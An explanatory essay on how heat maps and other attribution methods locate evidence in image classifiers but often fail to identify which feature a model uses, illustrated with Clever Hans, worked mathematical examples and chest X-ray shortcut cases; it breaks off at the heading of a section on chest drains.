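# Where a Model Looks and What It Uses: Locating Evidence and Identifying Features in AI Audits

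## What a heat map shows and what an auditor needs to know

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for a model that gets right answers from a cue with no proper connection to the task. A common tool for catching such models is the heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map. This picture scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. A heat map can show which part of a photograph or an X-ray influenced a decision, but not which property of that part the model used. The investigation of the horse makes this difference easy to follow, because the investigator had to find first where the cue came from and then which property the horse used.

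Hans's owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, asked questions, and the horse tapped out the answers with a forefoot. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and recognize musical notes, even when strangers questioned him while von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for deliberate tricks and found none. Some people still suspected that the questioner was involved, but that suspicion fits many explanations. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who led the inquiry that followed, half expected to find an involuntary whisper. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he spoke only inwardly.

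Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst settled the matter that autumn by changing one condition at a time. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) reports that he first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8 percent of 49 tests when only he could see the number card, and in 98 percent of 42 tests when the questioner knew the card too. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated the same sums knowing the totals, he got 29 right.

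So the answers came from the questioner. Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6 percent of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 percent of the 56 in which he could. In more than a third of the earlier tests with small blinders, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered around the edge, and he answered 72 percent of those correctly. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as "not seen", which made it look as if the horse did not need his eyes.

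The blinders showed that Hans relied on something visible about the questioner, but not what it was, because they hid posture, face, hands and gaze all at once. Pfungst noticed that von Osten bent forward a little after asking a question and jerked his head slightly upward when the count reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he lowered his head, Hans began tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. An upward jerk stopped the tapping, but sideways movements had no effect, and neither did putting a hand into a pocket full of carrots. Raising an arm also stopped the tapping, as did lifting a placard to cover the questioner's face. The cue was therefore upward movement at about head height, usually made by the head itself. Pfungst later estimated that von Osten's jerk was at most a fifth of a millimeter.

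### Training and shortcuts

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up an image's pixels and returns a score for each possible label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It computes these scores with a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Developers collect images that people have labeled, run them through the network, measure how far its scores are from the labels, and shift each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many thousands of times and then test the network on labeled images they had kept back. Nobody specifies which property of the images the network should use, so it can learn to use any property that reduces the error.

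In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the objects around, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned where stars appear and not what they look like. At least three rules fit the original pictures: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on test pictures from the same source, so those pictures can't show which rule a network has learned. The rule it learns depends partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same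 small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule.

They call a rule a shortcut if it does well on ordinary test images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. The word also refers to the feature the rule relies on. A feature is any property of the input that a model can respond to, such as a color, a texture or a shape, and a shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task.

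Collecting more images of the same kind does not reliably remove the problem. In general, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), two causal accounts of the data can match the same training distribution but differ on which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. The usual check before release does not help much either. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that the images developers hold back for choosing and testing a model often contain the same shortcut as the training images, so accuracy stays high until the model is used on data from somewhere else. Recent general-purpose models have the problem too. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers prompted a model that handles both text and images to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the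 features it used most, which they named "wiring", picked out pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

### Making and reading a heat map

Accuracy figures don't reveal a shortcut, so auditors look for other evidence, such as a heat map, which is quick to produce. Its scores come from a procedure called an attribution method. The oldest kind of saliency map measures, for each pixel, how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An occlusion test covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Software then turns the scores into colors and lays them over the image.

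A bright patch therefore means that the pixels there mattered a lot to this output, as measured by this method. Each pixel gets a single number, which doesn't show whether the pixel mattered because of color or shape. If several internal calculations used the same pixel, the number combines their contributions. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show the result on a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map is brightest over the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The viewer has to guess whether the model responded to the color of the eye and stripe, their shape, or both.

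Even the location a map highlights calls for some caution. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that different attribution methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews one popular method, which builds its map from a network's internal activity, and finds that papers often leave unclear which internal activity they used, so two maps can look alike but explain different things. In the experiments of *Feature salience* (2026), importance scores tracked a feature's brightness or contrast, regardless of what the model had learned. Barez and colleagues conclude that attribution methods help with triage, debugging and a first audit, but are not enough when an auditor needs to explain the model's internal computation. That seems about right.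 If maps of ten thousand X-rays repeatedly highlight areas outside the lungs, an auditor has good reason to start by investigating those areas.

### Localization, identification and reliance

Suppose an auditor examines a chest X-ray to which a hospital's classifier gives a pneumonia score of 0.94. The heat map is brightest over a small metal marker in the upper corner, which technicians use to show left and right. Most of the pneumonia images in the training data came from a ward that used a bright, round marker with the letter L, placed in the upper corner. Most of the healthy images came from a clinic that used a dull, square marker with the letter R, placed lower down. The marker's letter, brightness, shape and position therefore each predict pneumonia in the training data, and a model that used any one of them could produce the same bright patch.

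A heat map is used for localization, which means finding where in the image the evidence lies. The auditor can check the map by covering the marker with a patch that matches the background. If the score drops to 0.30, something about the marker mattered.

Identification means finding out which feature at that place the model responds to. Covering the marker cannot settle this, because the cover removes the letter, the brightness and the shape together. The auditor has to change one property while leaving the others alone, as Pfungst did with his head and arms. Replacing the L with an R on the same bright disc might leave the score at 0.94, while dimming the disc might bring it down to 0.35. These results would show that, on this image, the model responds to brightness and hardly at all to the letter.

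An auditor needs to know the model's reliance on that feature, which is how much the output changes when someone changes the feature and holds the rest fixed. Here, changing the marker lowers the score by 0.59, which is a large drop. If the score had fallen only from 0.94 to 0.91, the marker would have had a small effect and would not be the reason for the diagnosis. The heat map might look much the same in both cases, since software commonly scales the colors to the highest value in each map. One image proves little, so the auditor would want the average change over many images.

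An auditor can easily answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another. *Mask of truth* (2024) reports a localization experiment in which researchers blanked out the lungs in chest X-rays, using a box that removed a large part of the image. They trained and tested models on what remained. The models still detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) The masked images evidently still contained plenty of evidence, but an auditor cannot tell from the AUC whether it was a tube, a text marker, the patient's build or perhaps the size of the blank box.

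Identifying a feature also doesn't show that a network relies on it, because a network may carry information about a feature and make little use of it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, cite work finding that clinical models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but that this did not always lead to unfair predictions. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, argues that existing methods are useful for finding shortcuts but cannot measure how much a shortcut affects a model's performance.

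### What to do about the marker

The auditor can't stop at the heat map, because the four explanations call for different responses. Each predicts problems on different images, and a repair that would fix the problem under one explanation would not fix it under another.

| Feature of the marker that the model uses | New images likely to mislead it | A change that would leave the problem in place |
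|---|---|---|
| Letter | Clinic images on which a technician used an L | Dimming every marker |
| Brightness | Images with a pacemaker or other bright metal | Using the same letter everywhere |
| Shape | Images with a round button or electrode | Dimming every marker |
| Position | Images with some other object in the upper corner | Using identical markers, each in its usual place |

In the brightness row, the model responds to bright metal, so it may go wrong on images that contain no marker. An auditor who wrote down "the model uses the marker" would not think to check those images.

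Covering the marker on every image is sometimes enough. Achara and colleagues tested a repair that works from location alone. They compared the regions that mattered to the model under audit with those that mattered to a second model, trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex. Where the overlap suggested a shortcut, they weakened those regions of the image at test time, which narrowed the accuracy gap for the worst-served group. They did not have to name the visual feature, which helps because networks can pick up cues that people cannot see. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, which clinicians generally cannot do. But this kind of repair suits a shortcut that stays in one place, apart from anything the diagnosis needs. Covering the corner of an X-ray removes no diagnostic information, but covering a wire that crosses the lung may also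 hide the disease. Covering the marker also does not stop the model from using the pacemaker as a shortcut.

Methods that retrain the model also differ in what the auditor must already know, as Delzer and Bender's review shows. One family penalizes the network during training for high attribution scores in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant, so knowing the location is enough. Group distributionally robust optimization instead trains the network to do well on whichever group of images it handles worst, and it needs a label on each training image saying whether the shortcut is present. Someone has to decide which feature that label records. Labeling images as "has an L marker" produces different groups from labeling them as "has a bright object", and if the model uses brightness, grouping by L marker can leave the images it fails on mixed in with the rest. Delzer and Bender found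 that needing such labels limits many of these methods in practice, because labeling by hand is often infeasible and the automatic tool they tried did poorly with complex features and very small groups.

Developers can correctly identify a shortcut and still repair the model incompletely. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, removing a known shortcut can make a model rely on others that nobody has found. It also says that the usual evaluation, accuracy on images without the known shortcut, does not establish that the model now uses anything relevant to the task. *Peel, Don't Whack* discusses this move to other shortcuts under the name "Whac-a-Mole". In the invented hospital, for example, if the developers dim every marker and retrain, the letter, shape and position still separate ward from clinic as well as before, and the next heat map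 may be bright over the same corner.

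## Why one heat map fits several features: the formal argument

In the invented hospital, the marker's letter, brightness, shape and position could each have produced the same bright patch. This can happen because attribution methods give each pixel one number, but a feature such as a shape depends on many pixels at once, and quite different calculations over those pixels can lead to the same numbers. Examples with two pixels or a single patch are enough to show this.

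### How four methods score a pixel

F(x) is the score a model gives one label, such as "pneumonia", for an image x with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on.

The occlusion score of a region is F(x) minus the output on a copy of the image with that region covered. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a gray square as the cover. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that a width of 35 pixels gave a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

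The oldest saliency maps are based on the input gradient, which for pixel i is the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed a map of these slopes in a single backward pass. But a slope only describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is 0, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1.

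Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, often a completely black one. It fades the baseline into the real image in a straight line and collects the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The bracket in front is the total change in pixel i, and the integral is the average slope as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½ and the input changes by 2, so its score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores of all the pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It extends to many pixels the fact that adding up a slope along a path gives the total rise.

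Layer-wise relevance propagation also produces scores with a fixed total. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines it by a conservation rule, which requires the relevance scores within each layer, from the last back to the pixels, to add up to F(x). One way to satisfy the rule is to divide each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 3 and 1.

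Bach and colleagues point out that conservation does not determine a unique map or guarantee a meaningful one. Suppose a model reaches its output of 4 by adding +5 from one pixel and −1 from another. Scores of 5 and −1 satisfy conservation. So do scores of 3.33 and 0.67, which come from dividing the 4 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. But the score of 0.67 makes the second pixel look like evidence for the label, when that pixel counted against it.

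Methods can disagree even when their scores have the same total and nobody has made a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie the popular tool SHAP. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the inputs are switched from their baseline values to their real ones, one at a time, in every possible order. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and 0 and real values of 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients credits all of it to the input with the value 1, while Shapley values credit each input with ½. They write that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want every published map to come with a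 statement of the choices behind it, such as what it treats as absent and which baseline it uses.

### Many pixels, one feature

A pattern such as an L shape involves several pixels, and even contrast, one of the simplest patterns, needs two. Suppose an image has two pixels, a = 3 and b = 1. A brightness model computes a + b, and a contrast model computes 2(a − b), so both output 4. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the pixels 3 and 1 for the brightness model, and 6 and −2 for the contrast model. Many displays drop the signs and scale the colors to the highest value. For both models, these displays show the first pixel at full strength and the second at one third, so the two heat maps are identical.

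Keeping the signs would have helped there, but it doesn't help in the next case. Suppose a patch of an image has a shape s and a color c, each equal to 0 or 1, where s = 1 means the patch contains a disc and c = 1 means it is red. The image shows a red disc, and blanking the patch makes both values 0. Four models ignore the rest of the image, which stays the same.

| Model | Output on the red disc | Drop after blanking the patch | Drop after changing only the color | Drop after changing only the shape |
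|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: 4s | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Color: 4c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum: 2s + 2c | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Combination: 4sc | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An occlusion test that covers the patch gives a score of 4 in every row, so no choice of colors or scaling for the heat map can distinguish the models. Changing only the patch's color identifies the shape model and the sum model, but the color model and the combination model both drop by 4. An auditor who stopped here might report that the model "uses color", which would be true of both. Changing only the shape separates these two, because the color model still outputs 4 for a red square, while the combination model outputs 0.

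Integrated gradients scores individual pixels. If the baseline is the same image with the patch blanked, completeness fixes the total score over the patch at 4 for every model, so models can differ only in how that total is spread over the pixels. A shape model might put more of it along the edge of the disc, for instance. But a bright edge would only hint that the model uses shape, because a model that compares the patch's color with the color around it could also produce one.

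### Features that never come apart

Suppose that every patch in the hospital's archive is either a red disc or blank. Then s and c are always equal, and all four models output 4 on the discs and 0 on the blanks. Their accuracy and errors are the same, and no statistic computed from their inputs and outputs can tell them apart. This limit applies to every method that only observes how a model behaves on the archive. To distinguish the models, someone has to find or make an image in which the features differ, such as a red square. Examining a model's internals does not solve the problem by itself. If an auditor names an internal unit after the archive images that activate it, a unit that responds to red and a unit that responds to discs will look the same.

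*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result: when features are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks the other, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. It relies on training being able to produce equally good models that depend on different features. For example, one training run might produce a model that depends more on the marker's letter, and another a model that depends more on its brightness. A faithful ranking must put the letter first for one model and the brightness first for the other. That change in order would make the ranking unstable, and leaving the two features unordered would make it incomplete.

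An auditor who examines one finished model can give up stability, since other models don't matter to the audit. The finding then applies only to that model. If the hospital retrains the model on the same images, the auditor should repeat the edits, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

### Inputs that cancel noise

A heat map can also be bright over an input that carries no evidence about the label. Suppose a model must predict z from two inputs, x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise independent of z. The input x₂ alone carries no information about z, yet the best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. If z and n are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the best guess from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with an average squared error of ½. Adding x₂ reduces the error to zero, so a model trained to minimize error will use it. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor.

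On an image where z = 1 and n = 5, the model receives x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5 and outputs 1. The input gradients are 1 and −1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 6 and −5, and setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 6. These numbers describe the model correctly, but a strong score for x₂ doesn't mean that x₂ by itself is related to z. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), a suppressor becomes related to the target once the other input is known, which is why a model can use it to improve its prediction. Here, if x₁ is known to be 6, learning that x₂ is 5 is enough to work out that z is 1.

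In the invented hospital, some X-rays might come out lighter all over than others, for reasons unrelated to disease. Pneumonia also makes parts of the lungs look lighter, so a model could judge the lungs better by subtracting the lightness of an empty corner. The heat map would be bright over that corner, and an auditor would probably suspect a shortcut, even though the model was using the corner to correct for overall lightness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example from tabular data. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure changes with age. A model then needs age to interpret the reading, so age gets a high score. The paper lists methods that give importance to suppressors such as age, including input gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP.

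They also argue that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. The output x₁ − x₂ is independent of the noise because, when the noise changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ shift by the same amount. But editing only the recorded value of x₂ changes the output. Whether the model counts as relying on a feature therefore depends on what the auditor holds fixed. Painting over the empty corner would change the diagnosis, but retaking the X-ray at a different exposure would not. Only the second test shows that the model handles exposure properly.

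*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of importance that differ in this example: influence on the model's decision, and a statistical relation to the target. For linear models, the second can be computed from each input's covariance with the output, which here is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which fits a simple linear model around one image and then measures how each input varies with that linear model's output among similar training images.

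In one test case for PatternLocal, the label depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The model sees s₁ + d, s₂ − d and the noise d. The best model subtracts d from the first input, adds it to the second and multiplies the results. Its gradient with respect to d is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero, so gradient maps highlight the noise. PatternLocal gives d a score of zero. The method needs representative training data, which an outside auditor may not have. It also leaves an input that the model uses off the map, so it would be the wrong choice for checking whether tampering with that input could change the diagnosis.

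### The impossibility theorems

So far, the maps have at least found inputs that affect the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show that some popular methods can't be trusted even for that. They ask whether an auditor can tell from a pixel's score how the output behaves when that pixel changes a little, such as whether it responds to a watermark pixel or stays the same.

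Bilodeau and colleagues treat the audit as a test with a specificity and a sensitivity. Specificity is the chance that the auditor clears a model that does not respond to the pixel, and sensitivity is the chance that the auditor catches one that does. Each is a worst-case figure, calculated for whichever model is hardest to judge. Guessing always gives a sum of 1. For example, tossing a coin gives ½ for each, and flagging every model gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Under two assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method can exceed a sum of 1.

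"Complete" means the same as it does for integrated gradients, except that the baseline may be an average over many images. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the score it would have had if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Occlusion is not complete. In the combination model 4sc, removing the shape or the color alone lowers the output by 4, so the two scores add up to 8 instead of 4.

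The first assumption is that the pixel can vary within some range around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. A light gray pixel with a black baseline meets this condition. The second is that the set of possible models includes any behavior near the image that the auditor wants to test for, extended by straight-line pieces farther away. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

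A one-pixel example shows the core of the proof. Suppose the output F depends only on a pixel whose value is 1, and the baseline value is 0. Linearity and completeness together force the pixel's score to be F(1) − F(0), whatever the model does in between. Now take a model whose output climbs from 0 to 4 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5 and then stays at 4. Take another whose output stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.8 and then climbs steeply, passing 4 when the pixel reaches 1. The pixel gets a score of 4 in both models. But if the pixel changes from 1 to 0.9, the first model's output stays at 4 and the second model's output falls to 2. In a third model, which outputs 4 everywhere, the pixel gets a score of 0, even though this model behaves like the first one near the image. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that any score can occur with any behavior near the image.

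The plain input gradient would pass this test. It is 0 for the flat model and 20 for the steep one, and the paper proves that it answers the question perfectly if the changes are small enough. Integrated gradients improved on the plain gradient by taking in the whole path from the baseline, but that makes it unreliable here. It measures how the output got from the baseline to its present value, whereas the plain gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change now.

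The theorem describes a worst case, which may never occur in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the scores with the effect of changing the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image tests used single pixels, which matter very little on their own, so the results are weaker evidence about a map that is bright over a whole marker.

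They recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether an output responds to ten watermark pixels, an auditor can repeatedly change those pixels at random and rerun the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90 percent of the models whose output moves by over 1 percent when the pixels change by 5 percent, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the approach only works when there are few things to vary. For a marker with hundreds of pixels, an auditor would do better to vary its color and shape than its individual pixels.

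### "Where, not what", and the case for other coordinates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the same point without the mathematics in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a heat map shows where a network is looking but not how it uses what it finds there. Her example is a photograph of a dog with two almost identical heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The husky map seems reassuring because it highlights the snout and a paw, but the flute map highlights the same places as evidence for a flute.

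Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, applied the criticism to medicine. *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their worry that an explanation can look plausible at first but prove spurious on closer inspection. Thomas Fel reached a similar view after developing several attribution methods. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024, posted online in 2025), reports that such methods helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that the maps show only where the model looks, not what it detects there. Fel then scored concepts, meaning features that a person can name, instead of pixels.

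Cinà and colleagues accept the criticism for images but think it goes too far as a general claim. A single pixel value means nothing by itself, whereas each column in a hospital's table of patient records already has a meaning. If the column for systolic blood pressure gets the highest score, any clinician knows what that score refers to. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the problem comes from using pixels as units rather than from attribution itself.

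Two problems remain even with meaningful units. Age in Haufe and colleagues' example is a clear column and still a suppressor. Patterns across columns are also a problem, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, and the four models illustrate it. Suppose an auditor could apply integrated gradients directly to s and c, with both at 0 in the baseline. The shape model would get scores of 4 and 0, and the color model 0 and 4, so the scores would now differ between these two models. The sum model would get 2 and 2. The combination model would get the same scores, because the slope of 4sc with respect to s rises from 0 to 4 along the path and averages 2, so the scores can't show whether a model needs both features or adds them up.

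For images, someone has to build the new units. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, did this for color. They started from RISE, a method that blacks out random parts of an image thousands of times and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Their version, MC-RISE, fills the hidden parts with red, green, blue, white or black paint and draws a separate map for each color. The value for pixel p and color k is:

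S(p, k) = average output with p painted in color k − average output with p left alone

If every color of paint lowers the output, they infer that the model needs the texture or shape at that place, not its overall color. If some colors lower the output and others leave it unchanged, color matters. On a traffic sign with a white arrow, painting over the arrow lowered the output whatever the color, while the effect of painting around the edge depended on the color. The maps also helped explain why a model had mistaken a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles", a sign with a white center. A standard heat map could only have highlighted the middle of the sign. Red paint there raised the score for the correct label, so they suspected that overexposure had washed out the sign's color.

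They also painted over pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. Lower scores mean a faster fall. On traffic signs, one network scored 0.020 with MC-RISE and 0.063 with RISE. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the gap was small (0.098 with MC-RISE and 0.105 with RISE), and many of the maps hardly differed by color. The test favors MC-RISE because the pixels are painted in whichever color the maps mark as most damaging.

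The four models expose a weakness in the method. Flat paint over the whole patch always destroys the shape. Red paint on the red disc removes the shape and keeps the color, while blue paint removes both. The color model drops by 0 and 4, which shows that it uses color. But the shape model and the combination model both drop by 4 whichever paint is used. Under Hatakeyama and colleagues' rule, an auditor would conclude that color is irrelevant to both, which is wrong for the combination model. To catch the mistake, the auditor would need to test a blue disc, which flat paint over the whole patch cannot produce.

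Frequencies are another possible choice. They describe how quickly brightness varies across an image, from smooth shading (low) to fine detail (high). In the two-pixel image, the average of the pixels, 2, represents the low frequency, and half their difference, 1, represents the high one. Integrated gradients over these two numbers gives 4 and 0 for the brightness model and 0 and 4 for the contrast model, whose pixel maps had looked the same. Sarpong and Commey mention versions of integrated gradients whose path runs through blurred copies of the image, and Hatakeyama and colleagues planned to add masks that blur. But a frequency usually describes the whole image, so unless the auditor works patch by patch, a map over frequencies loses the location information that the heat map provided.

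In each case the auditor has to choose the units in advance. MC-RISE won't reveal that a model uses the letter on a marker, because it doesn't vary letters. Cinà and colleagues sketch a way to test a guess about what an ordinary heat map means. If the guess is that a map of a dog photograph highlights the tail, the auditor collects other images that produce similar maps and checks that they highlight tails too, then collects images of animals with tails and checks that their maps are similar. The test is sensible, but its result depends on which images are collected. If every animal in the collection has either both a tail and fur or neither, "the model responds to fur" may pass just as easily.

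## Case reports: hospital markers, chest drains and watermarks

The invented hospital, with its bright L on the ward and dull R in the clinic, resembles a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as an outside test. Together, the three collections held 158,323 images. According to labels drawn from radiologists' reports, pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

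A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when each source was tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Most of the patients with pneumonia in the combined set came from Mount Sinai and most of those without it came from NIH, so a network can raise its AUC a lot by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

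Networks trained at a single hospital also tended to lose accuracy elsewhere. The Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, and the NIH network from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but those included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could have missed a real drop.

### Which sign of the hospital?

To check whether the networks were relying on which hospital a patient came from, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained and tested a network on each group.

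| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the two hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks relied on some sign of the hospital. It doesn't show which sign, because changing the hospitals' pneumonia rates changes how well every hospital-specific feature predicts pneumonia.

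The X-rays contained many signs of which hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. The study's heat maps describe this network, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. They were especially bright in the corners of the image, and on some X-rays they highlighted the metal token that marks left or right. But the network didn't need the token. The researchers divided each image into 49 squares, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 percent confidence.

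The network may therefore have used the token, the scanner, or the way each hospital processed and compressed its images. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from inpatient ones without error. The researchers looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were also stored with inverted colors, so that air looked white, and carried distinctive text about the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. A heat map might well highlight that text, but it would have no obvious place to show the inverted colors, which affect every pixel.

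Covering the token, inverting the colors and recompressing the files in separate tests would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. A later paper, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), took a related approach by training a pneumonia network to ignore view position (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front). This network did better at outside hospitals than one trained in the standard way. Ordinary networks therefore probably used view position, although training a network to ignore it may also make the network ignore features that correlate with it, such as signs of a portable scanner.

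It is also possible to leave the images alone and change which patients are in the test. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, did this with a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could also predict the scanner model perfectly. They paired each of 207 X-rays showing a fracture with one that showed none, and made the pairs more alike in stages:

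| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model's performance was close to chance. An auditor who had matched only age and sex, the details most often available, would have concluded that the model could detect fractures. But we can't tell from the table how much each variable contributed. Matching patients on their symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two main scanners, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may be partly due to the scanner.

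This model was also rather crude. It shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels a side and reduced it to ten numbers before classifying it, which could easily have lost a thin fracture line. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model from Adelaide that first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept much more detail. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching, although the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match.

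### A chest drain in the right place

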